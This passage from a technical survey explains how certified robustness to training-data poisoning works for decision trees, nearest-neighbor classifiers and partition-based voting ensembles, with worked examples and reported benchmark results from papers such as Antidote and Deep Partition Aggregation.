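A detail of the definition can also make a threat model asymmetric. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) measures poisoning by the total change to all images, which is symmetric, but its perturbation space contains only the datasets that a given poison-crafting algorithm produces within the bound. There is no guarantee that this algorithm could produce the clean images from the poisoned ones. Including every dataset within the bound, however it was produced, restores the symmetry.

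Finally, when a budget is stated as a share, its size depends on whether the share is of the observed set or the clean set. If the attacker contributed up to 10% of an observed set of 1,000 points, the defender has to consider at most 100 removals. If the 10% refers to the clean set, the defender has to consider at most 90, because 91 additions would imply a clean set of 909 points, and 10% of that is only 90.9.

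### One formula, two claims

A certificate of stability under $r$ removals has the formula

$$\forall\, T' \in \mathrm{Rem}_r(T): \quad L(T')(x) = L(T)(x).$$

If $T$ is the clean set and the attacker can delete points, the certificate guarantees that future deletions of up to $r$ points can't change the label of $x$. This guarantee is also useful without an attacker, for example when users ask a company to delete their records. Sosnin and colleagues treat such requests, which the field calls unlearning, in the same framework as poisoning.

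If $T$ is the observed set and the attacker may have added up to $r$ of its points, the formula guarantees that the model would have given $x$ the same label if trained without them, whichever points they are.

A program that checks the formula gives the same output whether the user treats the starting set as clean or observed. Only the threat model and the choice of starting set determine what the certificate means. "Robust to ten poisoned points" is therefore ambiguous when the proof considers ten removals.

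The backward reading also makes sense when nobody suspects an attack. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) consider every hypothetical unbiased version of a dataset and the predictions each would produce. They can compute the effect exactly for linear models with label errors, and they find that in real datasets the predictions for many test inputs depend on which version is used for training. Gupta and colleagues propose using robustness to contest predictions. Someone refused a loan could point out that a handful of wrong labels in the training data would have been enough to cause the refusal. That argument concerns errors already in the data, but for label flips the calculation is the same as for future errors.

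Self-reversing threat models avoid the ambiguity. Levine and Feizi prove that if their method computes a radius on a training set $T$, every set $U$ within that symmetric distance of $T$ leads to the same prediction. They call $U$ the poisoned set, but the distance is the same in both directions, so a defender can compute the radius on the observed set $O$ and let $U$ be the unknown clean set $C$. *Run-Off Election* (2023) also counts insertions and deletions together. It describes its certificate as going from the clean set to the poisoned one, but a defender can use it in reverse in the same way.

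### Two learners that separate the claims

A prediction can stay the same under removals yet change after a single addition, as we saw with the nearest-neighbor learner. The opposite can also happen, and two tiny learners show what each case means for the two claims.

If a nearest-neighbor learner has white training points at distances 1, 2 and 3 from $x$ and a black point at distance 10, it labels $x$ white. Removing any two points doesn't change that label, but adding one black point at distance 0.5 does.

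A spam filter that works by lookup flags a message if the training data contain an identical message labeled as spam, and otherwise lets it through. Suppose the data contain exactly one such copy of $x$. The filter will still flag $x$ after any number of additions, because they leave that copy in place, but it will let $x$ through if the copy is removed.

| | Two removals | One removal | One addition |
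|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | label stays white | label stays white | label can turn black |
| Lookup | message can get through | message can get through | message stays flagged |

What the nearest-neighbor result guarantees depends on which set the certificate starts from. If the four points are the observed set and the attacker added at most two of them, the label was also white before the attack, even though one more addition could flip it. If the four points are instead the clean set and the attacker adds points, the claim "robust to two poisoned points" is false.

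The lookup filter is the opposite case. If its data are the clean set, an attacker who can only add points cannot remove the flag on $x$. If its data are the observed set and may contain one added point, the removal check correctly fails, because the matching copy could itself be the poison, planted by someone who wanted a competitor's newsletter blocked.

The gap also appears on real data. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) trained a nearest-neighbor classifier on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and measured its robustness on 10,000 test images. This classifier labels an image by a vote among the $K$ closest training points. It was far more robust to removals than to additions or replacements. A likely reason is that when the attacker removes one neighbor, the next-closest image takes its place and usually shows the same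 digit, whereas an added image with a wrong label displaces a correct one from the vote. Using this classifier's removal radius as a measure of its resistance to poisoning in general would therefore overstate that resistance considerably.

The three white points in the four-point example do not strengthen a certificate that has to cover additions. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) bounds the damage by how far poisoned examples can shrink the lead in the vote. Each can shrink it by at most two, as a replacement does under the majority rule. When $K = 1$, the lead is a single vote, so the certified radius is zero wherever the training points lie.

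### Denying a certificate and forging one

A defender who certifies from $O$ is computing on data that the attacker may have shaped. It is natural to worry that the attacker could shape the certificate as well. Suppose the attacker added at most $r$ points and $O$ passes the $r$-removal check for $x$. Then:

1. Since $O \in \mathrm{Add}_r(C)$, the reversal gives $C \in \mathrm{Rem}_r(O)$.
2. The check establishes $L(S)(x) = L(O)(x)$ for every $S \in \mathrm{Rem}_r(O)$.
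3. $C$ is one of these sets, so $L(C)(x) = L(O)(x)$.

The defender can conclude that the attack on $x$ failed without finding the poisoned points or knowing whether there are any. The proof works for any other threat model if the check covers the reverse of the changes that model allows.

An attacker who knows about the check still can't forge a certificate within the budget. If the added points change the label of $x$, then $C$ is a member of $\mathrm{Rem}_r(O)$ that gives $x$ a different label, so a sound method will not issue a certificate.

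However, the attacker can prevent a prediction from being certified. In the earlier example, the majority learner has seven white and three black points. Suppose the defender allows for two additions and the attacker adds two black points. White still wins, 7 to 5, so the prediction doesn't change. But removing two white points now gives a tie, so the check fails. If the defender sends uncertified cases to a human reviewer, an attacker could use this to overload the reviewer without changing any labels.

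*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes the same asymmetry for a different kind of guarantee. Its learner receives the corrupted data and returns a label and a level $\eta$. The label is correct, not just unchanged by the attack, if the attacker replaced at most a share $\eta$ of the data and the true rule belongs to a known class. An attacker may be able to make the learner report low confidence on a chosen input, but cannot make it return a wrong label with high confidence.

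The method keeps every rule in the class that disagrees with at most a share $\eta$ of the observed data. The true rule fits all the clean points, so it disagrees with at most that share of the observed points and is always kept. If all the kept rules give $x$ the same label, that label is correct. Suppose each rule in the class is "white up to some cut, black above it", and the observed points are the numbers 1 to 10, with 1 to 5 white and 6 to 10 black. If the attacker may have corrupted one of the ten, the cut could lie anywhere from 4 up to just below 7. Inputs up to 4 are then certain to be white and inputs from 7 upward are certain to be black, but the labels of inputs in between are uncertain.

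Balcan and colleagues show that no learner could do substantially better, because the data don't determine which low-error rule is the true one. Certified correctness therefore depends on the assumption about the class. They also consider the case where no rule in the class is perfect even on uncorrupted data. The learner can then make a confident mistake, but only on an input that every low-error rule in the class gets wrong.

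Forging a removal certificate becomes possible once one of its premises fails. The toy learners show how (these cases are analysis, not published attacks):

- **The budget is too small.** The defender allows for two additions, but the attacker adds three black points to the nearest-neighbor data, at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. After any two removals a black point is still closest. The check passes and certifies the attacker's label.
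- **The kind of change is wrong.** The attacker deletes the matching copy from the spam filter's data, and the message gets through. No further removal can bring the flag back, so the removal check passes for every budget. The correct check for a deletion attack considers additions, and it would fail at once, because restoring the copy flags the message.

Such failures are hard to notice because the certificate looks the same as a valid one. In the budget example, the attacker used three black points, one more than the assumed limit, and the resulting change was certified. If there had been only two, removing both would have exposed the change.

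The proof also needs a method that is sound on the set the attacker chose. Gao and colleagues distinguish certificates that hold for all training sets from those that hold only for most. One of their proofs, for linear classifiers on data of a particular shape, requires the training set to represent the underlying population well. A defender can reasonably expect this of a random clean sample but can't assume it of a set that an attacker has edited.

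Knowing something about individual points shrinks the reverse perturbation set. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) considers defenders who know that part of their data is clean, or that the attacker could reach only certain classes. In its example, the attacker can poison at most two of 40 training samples. If the poisoning consists of additions, the defender has $1 + 40 + 780 = 821$ possible clean sets to check, or $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ if 30 of the samples are known to be clean. A defender who finds a poisoned point can also delete it and continue with a budget of $r - 1$.

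However, the certificate can be wrong if the defender lists a poisoned point as verified. For example, if the attacker plants one black point at distance 0.5 in the nearest-neighbor data and the defender lists it as verified, the restricted check never removes it and certifies black. Methods for detecting poison have a similar weakness. According to work that Han and colleagues cite, five methods that rely on a trusted set of clean examples stopped working when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

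The defender learns less from a failed check than from a passed one. An incomplete method may fail only because it is too imprecise. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) addresses this problem for nearest-neighbor classifiers. Its method first narrows the search with an approximate analysis and then tests concrete training sets for a violation, so it can often settle cases that earlier methods left open. But if the search starts from the observed set, a violation shows only that a possible clean set would have given another label. The data may never have looked like that, so a failed check is not evidence of an attack.

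### What figures computed on clean data estimate

Researchers mostly evaluate certificates on standard benchmarks, which they presume to be clean. Drews and colleagues, for instance, run Antidote on benchmark data but interpret the result as though an attacker might already have contributed to the data. Readers can easily mistake the resulting percentage for accuracy under attack.

Suppose a removal check with $r = 10$ certifies 60% of the test inputs of a benchmark. This proves that deleting any ten training points would not change those predictions, so if up to ten of the benchmark's training points were planted, they did not change those predictions either. For a defender who fears additions and will run the check on other data, the 60% is an estimate of how often the check will succeed when there has been no attack, and the remaining 40% is an estimate of the share of predictions the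 defender will have to treat as undecided although nothing is wrong. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the defender's data resemble the benchmark.

The 60% doesn't bound accuracy after ten additions. If every input in a test set has the neighborhood of the four-point example and white is always correct, certified accuracy for two removals is 100%. But an attacker who can add one point, chosen separately for each input, can reduce accuracy to zero.

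Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if the certificates start from the clean set $C$ and cover the training sets an attacker could make from it. For an attacker who adds points, this requires certificates against additions to $C$. When certified accuracy is computed on the observed set $O$ instead, each input it counts has the correct label under $O$ and, if the threat model is right, under $C$ as well. This certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of the present model and on the accuracy the model would have had without the attacker, but not on accuracy after a new attack.

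A defender may also want to know which predictions would stay correct and still earn a certificate after an attack. Balcan and colleagues define this region for their own learner as the set of inputs on which it is confident for every corrupted dataset the attacker could produce from $C$.

The same idea can be worked out for removal checks. The attacker adds up to $r$ points to $C$, and the check then removes up to $r$ points from the result. Together, these two steps reach exactly the sets that contain at most $r$ new points and lack at most $r$ old ones:

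$$\bigcup_{O \in \mathrm{Add}_r(C)} \mathrm{Rem}_r(O) = \mathrm{Max}_r(C).$$

Assuming the check is complete, a certificate is safe from denial if and only if the learner gives $x$ the same label on all of $\mathrm{Max}_r(C)$. This is stricter than resistance to $r$ additions. The majority learner keeps its label under three additions, but its radius for $\mathrm{Max}_r$ is 1. As the 7-to-5 case showed, an attacker with two additions cannot change the label but can still block the certificate.

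For symmetric distance, the corresponding rule is to double the budget. An attack of size $r$ moves the training set by at most $r$, and the check covers sets up to a further $r$ away. A prediction that is stable up to a distance of $2r$ from the clean set therefore keeps its certificate at $r$. This makes a benchmark figure at budget $2r$ a lower bound on how many correct predictions a complete check could still certify after any attack of size $r$.

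Researchers could also poison a benchmark with a known attack, run the check on the poisoned data and count the remaining certificates. That would measure how well this attack prevents certification, but an attack designed to prevent certification might eliminate many more certificates.

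## Certificates that consider only removals from the observed set

Antidote, the decision-tree verifier of Drews and colleagues, starts from the observed set $O$ and covers every subset that lacks at most $r$ of its points, including every clean set that up to $r$ additions could have turned into $O$. The number of these subsets is

$$|\mathrm{Rem}_r(O)| = \sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{|O|}{i}.$$

For the 13 coloured points and up to two removals, this gives the 92 sets counted earlier. (In the paper, the sum starts at $i=1$, which leaves out the unchanged set, but the total of 92 includes it.) For 13,007 images and up to 50 removals, it gives about $10^{141}$. Antidote runs the tree learner on a compact description of all these sets together, which avoids training on each one separately.

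### The learner and the path of one input

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests and returns the majority label of the training points that gave the same answers. The learner chooses the tests greedily. A test $\varphi$ splits the training set $T$ into the points that pass, $T_\varphi$, and those that fail, $T_{\neg\varphi}$. Its score is

$$\mathrm{score}(T,\varphi) = |T_\varphi|\,\mathrm{imp}(T_\varphi) + |T_{\neg\varphi}|\,\mathrm{imp}(T_{\neg\varphi}), \qquad \mathrm{imp}(T) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i),$$

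where $p_i$ is the share of points with label $i$. The quantity $\mathrm{imp}$, called Gini impurity, is zero when all the points have the same label. The learner picks the test with the lowest score and repeats the procedure on each part, up to a fixed depth.

In the 13-point example the white points are 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the black ones are 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The cut at 10 leaves seven white and two black points on the left and only black points on the right, so its score is $9 \times 2 \times \tfrac79 \times \tfrac29 \approx 3.1$. The cut at 11 scores 4.2. (The paper gives 3.2, apparently a misprint, since its own formula yields 4.2.)

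A single input $x$ follows only one path through the tree, so Antidote builds only that path when proving something about $x$. After each test, it drops the training points whose result differs from that of $x$, and at the end it compares the label counts of the remaining points. For the input 5, the cut at 10 leaves the nine points on the left.

### Training on all the subsets at once

The compact description is a pair $\langle T, r\rangle$, which stands for all subsets of $T$ that lack at most $r$ points. Antidote replaces each step of the learner with a version that works on pairs and covers every result the step could produce on any of the subsets. Program analysts call this technique abstract interpretation.

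Keeping only the points that pass a test $\varphi$ turns $\langle T, r\rangle$ into $\langle T_\varphi, \min(r, |T_\varphi|)\rangle$. The budget stays at $r$, or falls to $|T_\varphi|$ if that is smaller, because all the removals could be of points that pass the test.

The share of each label becomes an interval. On the left branch, seven of the nine points are white, a share of 7/9. Removing two white points lowers the share to 5/7, the lower end of the interval, and removing both black points raises it to 1, the upper end. Ordinary interval arithmetic would divide a count between 5 and 7 by a total between 7 and 9, giving a looser lower end of 5/9, which no removal of two points can produce. Antidote computes the exact interval for the shares but uses ordinary interval arithmetic for the impurities and scores.

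Since the scores are now intervals, any of several tests could be the best. Antidote finds the smallest upper bound among the tests that are certain to leave points on both sides, and keeps every test whose lower bound does not exceed it.

The surviving tests may send $x$ to different groups of points. The simpler version of Antidote merges the resulting pairs:

$$\langle T_1, r_1\rangle \sqcup \langle T_2, r_2\rangle = \bigl\langle T_1 \cup T_2,\ \max(|T_1\setminus T_2| + r_2,\ |T_2 \setminus T_1| + r_1)\bigr\rangle .$$

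Merging can increase the budget enough to make a proof fail. Suppose the budget is 1 for the nine points on the left, $x$ is 4, and the cuts at 3 and at 4 both survive. The cut at 4 keeps the points 0 to 4, and the cut at 3 keeps 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Their union is all nine points again. Each group lacks four of those points, so Antidote has to raise the budget from 1 to 5. With five of the nine points missing, white's share could be as low as one half, and the proof fails.

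The more precise version avoids the loss by keeping a separate pair for each surviving test, but the number of pairs can multiply at every level of the tree. In either version, Antidote certifies the prediction if the lower bound on one label's share is above the upper bound on every other label's share, for every remaining pair.

The 13-point example is too small for these intervals to certify the prediction. With two removals, the score of the cut at 10 lies between 0 and 5.14, and the score of the cut at 3 lies between 1.71 and 11.35, so Antidote has to keep both cuts. The cut at 3 would group the input 5 with four white and five black points and so classify it as black. The prediction therefore remains undecided, although it is the same in all 92 trees. Drews and colleagues use the example only to explain the idea.

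More data would make the prediction easier to certify. Suppose there were a hundred points at each of the 13 values, with the same colours. With two removals, the score of the cut at 10 would lie between 307.8 and 312.5, and every other cut would score more than 416. Only the cut at 10 could then be chosen, and white's share would stay above 77%, so Antidote would certify the prediction.

### What Antidote proved

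The experiments cover five datasets and trees of depth 1 to 4. Three are small: Iris (flower species, 120 training points), Mammographic Masses (664) and Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (456). The other two are versions of the 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, one in black and white and one in shades of grey. For the images, Drews and colleagues tried to certify 100 randomly chosen test inputs. They began with a budget of one point and kept doubling it for the inputs that Antidote could still certify. An attempt failed if the intervals were inconclusive, memory ran out or an hour passed.

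On the grey images, trees of depth 2 classify 97.6% of the full test set correctly. With these trees, Antidote certified 38 of the 100 predictions against the removal of any 64 points, about 0.5% of the data. These proofs took about 800 seconds each on average and covered more than $10^{174}$ training sets. The paper's introduction gives the example of an image of a 7 that Antidote certified for 192 removals, or about $10^{432}$ training sets, in 90 seconds. That image is far from typical, since Antidote left most of the test images undecided at 64 removals.

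On the black-and-white images, at depth 3 and a budget of 64, the version with separate pairs certified 52 predictions, taking 32 seconds and 1,650 megabytes on average. The merging version certified 15, taking 0.7 seconds and 150 megabytes. With separate pairs, the average time rose steeply with depth, from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. On the grey images, every attempt at depth 3 timed out even at a budget of 0.05%, because shades of grey allow many more tests than black and white.

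A deeper tree is sometimes easier to certify. On Iris, the depth-1 tree has a leaf with the same number of training points from two species, so one removal could decide the label of every input that reaches that leaf. Adding a second test separates the two species and makes the predictions stable.

All these figures count unchanged predictions, whether right or wrong, so they are not certified accuracies. They show that a standard, unmodified learner can have provably stable predictions, even though decision trees have a reputation for changing a lot when the data change a little.

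### Why only removals

Drews and colleagues justify the perturbation set by assuming that an attacker contributes points to the training data, as in published attacks on face recognition and malware detection, and that the defender doesn't know which points these are. They contrast this with work in which the attacker modifies existing points. They kept the same definition of the perturbation set when they later presented Antidote in *Communications of the ACM*.

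They also point to a technical advantage of considering only removals. The pair $\langle T, r\rangle$ describes the perturbation set exactly, and each step of the learner changes only $T$ and $r$, so Antidote never has to list the subsets.

The paper does not explain why other kinds of change would be harder, but its method suggests several reasons. Removals fit the filtering step unusually well. If we take all subsets of $T$ that lack at most $r$ points and drop the points that fail a test, we get exactly the subsets of $T_\varphi$ that lack at most $r$ points, so a single test loses no precision. Additions need a longer description, because only new points that pass the test can be present after it. Replacements are harder still, because the old point may be on the left of a cut and the new one on the right. Each side, taken alone, can then lose up to $r$ points and gain up to $r$ points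 in any combination. Losses and gains need not be equal within a branch, and a description that drops the requirement that they be equal overall covers more training sets than the attacker could produce.

Removals also leave a finite number of possible training sets, each containing only points that the defender can inspect. The defender doesn't need to state which feature values a new point could have. Stating them matters for additions, as in the nearest-neighbor example.

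Removals can create new tests unless the list of possible tests is fixed. For real-valued features, Antidote's learner places cuts halfway between neighboring values in the training set. If 3, 4 and 7 are neighboring values and 4 is removed, a new cut appears at 5. Every cut created this way lies between two neighboring values of the observed set, in this case 4 and 7. Antidote can therefore represent all the cuts between 4 and 7 as one cut positioned somewhere from 4 up to 7, and it lets an input in that range take either branch. An attacker who adds points can also create cuts beyond the smallest or largest observed value, where no such range exists.

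### What the restriction leaves out

Suppose the attacker may also have deleted or overwritten clean points. The observed set then contains some poison, but it also lacks some points of the clean set $C$, and $C$ is no longer one of its subsets. The clean points that survived, $C \cap O$, are still a subset. If at most $r$ of the observed points are poisoned, a removal certificate establishes

$$L(O)(x) = L(C \cap O)(x).$$

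The prediction therefore matches the one that the surviving clean points alone would have produced. Given those surviving points, the poisoned points did not change the label, but the loss of the other clean points may have.

For example, under the majority rule, a clean set of five white and six black points gives the label black. The attacker overwrites three black points with white ones, so the defender observes eight white and three black. White stays ahead after any three points are removed, so the check certifies white with a budget of 3. The certificate is correct about the surviving clean points, five white and three black, but the attack has changed the prediction from black to white.

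If the attacker only deletes points, every observed point is clean, so $C \cap O = O$. The guarantee is then trivial, because both sides of the equation are the same prediction.

Label flips are a realistic case of overwriting. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, describe an attacker who opens a rogue mailbox and reports spam as legitimate mail. Their attack, Timber, flips up to $k$ training labels to reduce a tree's overall accuracy. It estimates the damage each possible flip would do and greedily makes the flips one by one. A plain greedy attack has to train a new tree for every candidate, or 2.5 million trees for 5,000 points and 500 flips. Timber avoids most of this training because one flip usually leaves the tests near the root unchanged, so it retrains only the part of the tree below the first test that changes. Calzavara and colleagues report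 that two representative defences weakened the attack without stopping it.

For a defender who faces Timber, an Antidote certificate with a budget of at least $k$ shows that discarding the mislabeled points would not change the prediction, but correcting their labels could still change it. In the majority example, correcting them would change the prediction from white back to black.

### Missing, fake and relabeled data

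The extension by Meyer and colleagues, called Antidote-P, covers additions and label flips as well. It shows that an infinite perturbation set need not prevent a proof, because a tree learner uses the training points only through counts. For a label with $c$ points out of $|T|$, adding up to $m$ arbitrary points puts its share between

$$\frac{c}{|T|+m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c+m}{|T|+m}.$$

The lower end occurs when all the new points have other labels, and the upper end when they all have this label. The new points' features affect only which branch they enter, and Antidote-P assumes that all $m$ of them may enter whichever branch it analyzes.

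For the nine points on the left branch of the small example, a budget of two gives white the following shares:

| Change | Lowest share of white | Highest share of white |
|---|---|---|
| Two removals | 5/7 (0.71) | 1 |
| Two additions | 7/11 (0.64) | 9/11 (0.82) |
| Two label flips | 5/9 (0.56) | 1 |

If the cut stays where it is, white loses its majority in this branch after five removals, five additions or three flips. Reaching a tie takes as many removals as additions, although two additions lower white's share more than two removals do.

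Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on three datasets about people: Drug Consumption, COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend) and Adult Income. They used trees of depth 2 for Adult Income (83% accuracy) and depth 1 for COMPAS (64%) and Drug Consumption (76%). The table gives the percentage of test inputs they could certify when the stated share of the training data was missing or had wrong labels.

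| Dataset | Training points | Missing, 0.2% | Wrong labels, 0.2% | Missing, 0.4% | Wrong labels, 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 52.9 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 20.6 |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 60.9 | 34.8 |

The high figures for Drug Consumption are less impressive than they look, since 0.2% of that dataset is only two or three points. The figures for COMPAS may be low because even the best first test separates the two labels poorly, so a small change in the counts can change which test is chosen or which label is in the majority.

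Predictions are harder to certify against combined removals and additions than against label flips alone. Antidote-P certified 71.5% of COMPAS predictions when 0.1% of the labels could be wrong. When 0.1% of the data could be missing and another 0.1% fake, it certified about half (the paper's table gives 52.9% and its text gives 50.5%). The combined budget covers every such flip and many other changes. An analyst who trusts the features and doubts only some labels can therefore certify more predictions by considering only label flips.

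The certified share also differed between groups. With up to 0.4% wrong labels in COMPAS, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. Antidote-P is incomplete, so its imprecision could have caused this gap. Meyer and colleagues tested this by changing the data at random, retraining and looking for predictions that flipped. They found more flips among Black people, which suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the data.

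But the result depended heavily on which errors they allowed. When only White people's negative labels could be wrong, on the assumption that the police had overlooked some of their offences, the gap nearly disappeared and Black men had the highest certified share. When only Black people's positive labels could be wrong, a gap opened at larger budgets. At budgets of 1.1% and above, Antidote-P certified 32.9% of White test inputs and no Black ones. Both assumptions describe unequal policing, but an auditor would report a very different disparity depending on which one they chose.

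### Nearest neighbors and the choice of K

*Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022) extends Antidote's definition to nearest-neighbor classifiers. In practice, training such a classifier means using the data to choose $K$, the number of neighbors that vote. The software hides one part of the training set, predicts the hidden labels from the rest, repeats this for the other parts and keeps the $K$ with the fewest errors.

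A poisoned point can therefore change the prediction for $x$ even when it is far from $x$. Li and colleagues give an example in which a distant poisoned point changes the best $K$ from 3 to 5, and the votes of the two extra neighbors reverse the prediction. A check of only the neighbors of $x$ would miss this.

The 2022 method could certify predictions but could not show that one was vulnerable. The 2023 method does both, because it tests concrete removals after its approximate analysis. It has to choose $K$ again for each removal. Doing this from scratch would be slow (about 30 minutes for 60,000 handwritten digits), so the method stores the errors from the original data and updates only those that the removal could affect.

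Li and colleagues compared the two methods on six datasets. The table gives percentages of test inputs.

| Dataset and budget | Certified, 2022 method | Certified, 2023 method | Shown to be changeable, 2023 method | Undecided, 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 3 | 73.3 | 86.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Digits, 16 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| Human activity, 97 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 26.8 | 0.8 |
| Letters, 190 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
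| MNIST digits, 180 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 23.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR10 photographs, 150 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 |

The 2023 method decides far more cases than the older one, so the paper presents it as much more accurate, but the two methods certified practically the same share of predictions on every dataset except Iris, which has only 15 test inputs. On CIFAR10, the older method had already certified every prediction that any sound method could certify. It left 64% of cases undecided, and in all of them some removal does change the prediction, which the older method could not show.

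The experimenters poisoned the training sets in these experiments by adding a random number of copies of existing points, up to the budget, with features and labels changed at random. This is closer to a defender's situation than a clean benchmark, but random changes are a weak substitute for an attacker who tries to prevent certification.

The comparison also includes the approach of *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, which certified only 10% of the CIFAR10 predictions at the same budget of 150. That approach takes $K$ as given. If the leading label $a$ has $s_a$ votes and the runner-up $b$ has $s_b$, the certified radius is

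$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + \mathbb{1}[a > b]}{2} \right\rceil - 1,$$

where the term $\mathbb{1}[a>b]$ is 1 if a tie would go to $a$ and 0 otherwise. The radius can't exceed $K/2$, so with $K = 5$ and a unanimous vote it is only 2.

Li and colleagues call this approach unsound because it ignores the influence of poison on $K$. They are right about software that chooses $K$ from the data, but the theorem is sound for a classifier whose $K$ is fixed in advance. The theorem covers additions and modifications, which a removal check does not, so part of the gap between 36% and 10% comes from assuming a stronger attacker.

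The same paper also certifies several test inputs together, which gives a stronger guarantee than certifying each separately, for a variant in which all training points within a fixed distance of a test input $x$ vote. If the test inputs have different predicted labels, each training point can support at most one of the predictions, because it has only one label. Removing or altering $e$ training points therefore takes away at most $e$ supporting votes in total across the inputs. Three poisoned points might be enough to change either of two predictions but not both. On handwritten digits with 1,000 poisoned points, this argument raised certified accuracy by 15.1%. The argument doesn't extend easily to a fixed $K$, where removing one voter brings in another and the neighbors of different inputs interact.

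### The fewest removals that change a prediction

If removing $k$ points changes the label, the certified radius is at most $k-1$. In the 13-point example, removing 7, 8, 9 and 10 changes the label of the input 5 from white to black. Without these four points, the best cut moves from 10 to 3, which groups 5 with the points 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14, all black. If the cut had stayed at 10, changing the label would have taken at least five removals, because the left branch has seven white points and two black ones.

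None of the 378 training sets produced by removing at most three points changes the label, but removing some set of four points does, so the true radius is 3. Antidote's certified radius is 0 because its intervals can't rule out the cut at 3 even for one removal.

For nearest neighbors, if the search by Li and colleagues finds that removing points can change a prediction, it returns a set of points whose removal does so. This set need not be the smallest, but repeating the search with smaller budgets narrows the range of possible radii. If the search certifies a budget of 9 and finds 10 points whose removal changes the prediction, the radius is exactly 9.

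For trees, Meyer and colleagues first tried random changes. Some of these altered predictions, but many predictions were neither certified as robust nor shown to be vulnerable. They called for more efficient searches for the smallest change that alters a prediction. Timber's retraining shortcut might help with such a search, but Timber flips labels and targets accuracy over many inputs. The number of flips doesn't convert directly into a number of removals, so Timber's results don't set an upper limit on Antidote's radii.

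### Removal checks in recent frameworks

In 2019, Drews and colleagues named neural networks as the natural next step and noted that their training involves randomness. By 2025, Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training covered removals, additions and bounded changes for models trained by gradient steps, including neural networks.

The framework uses removals mainly for unlearning, and models poisoning as an attacker changing existing points or inserting arbitrary ones. But as with Antidote, a removal certificate that starts from the observed set also covers an attacker who added points.

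## Voting ensembles: certificates against addition and removal

Unlike Antidote and the nearest-neighbor methods, voting ensembles change the learner so that one training point can influence only a small fraction of the individual models. The certificate depends only on the vote counts, so these models can be deep networks of any design.

### One part, one model, one vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the method of Levine and Feizi, splits the training set into $k$ parts and trains a separate model on each. A hash function $h$ turns each training point $t$ into a whole number, and the remainder of $h(t)$ after division by $k$ decides which part $t$ goes to. Each model votes on the label of an input $x$, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to the lower-numbered label.

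For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. Many other rules would work, but a point's hash must depend only on that point. Cutting a sorted dataset into equal blocks would violate this, because one new point near the start would push other points across every later boundary.

Adding or removing one training point changes at most one vote. To prove this, suppose the training sets $T$ and $U$ are the same except for one point $t$, which only one of them contains.

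1. The hash sends $t$ to a single part, say part $j$.
2. Every other point has the same hash as before, so all parts except $j$ have the same contents under $T$ and $U$.
3. Training is deterministic, so a part with the same contents produces the same model and the same vote.

Only the vote of part $j$ can differ. At worst it moves from the winning label $c$ to a rival $c'$, and the lead shrinks by two. If the symmetric distance between $T$ and $U$ is $r$, at most $r$ parts differ and the lead shrinks by at most $2r$. With $n_c$ votes for label $c$, the certified radius is therefore

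$$\hat r(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\bigl(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\bigr)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is a penalty of one vote for rivals that would win a tie.

Suppose 100 models classify a handwritten digit, and 60 vote for "1", 25 for "7", 9 for "4" and 6 for "9". "1" leads "7" by 35 votes. A tie between them goes to "1", so there is no penalty and the radius is $\lfloor 35/2 \rfloor = 17$. After 17 changes, "1" still wins by at least 43 votes to 42. An eighteenth change could let "7" win by 43 to 42.

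The 17 changes can be additions, removals or any mixture. A replacement uses up two of them, so the prediction withstands 8 replacements.

The certificate assumes that an attacker who changes one training point fully controls the vote of the model trained on it. This is pessimistic if the model has trained on a thousand images, because a real attack would probably need far more poisoned points. The assumption that the attacker can choose which parts of the training set to hit is more realistic, because the hash function is public and slightly editing an image changes which part it is assigned to.

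### The first results, and the price of more parts

A vote among $k$ models can't have a radius above $k/2$, so a large radius requires many parts, which leaves less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median radius in the table is the largest symmetric distance at which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified.

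| Dataset | Parts | Images per part, on average | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
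| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

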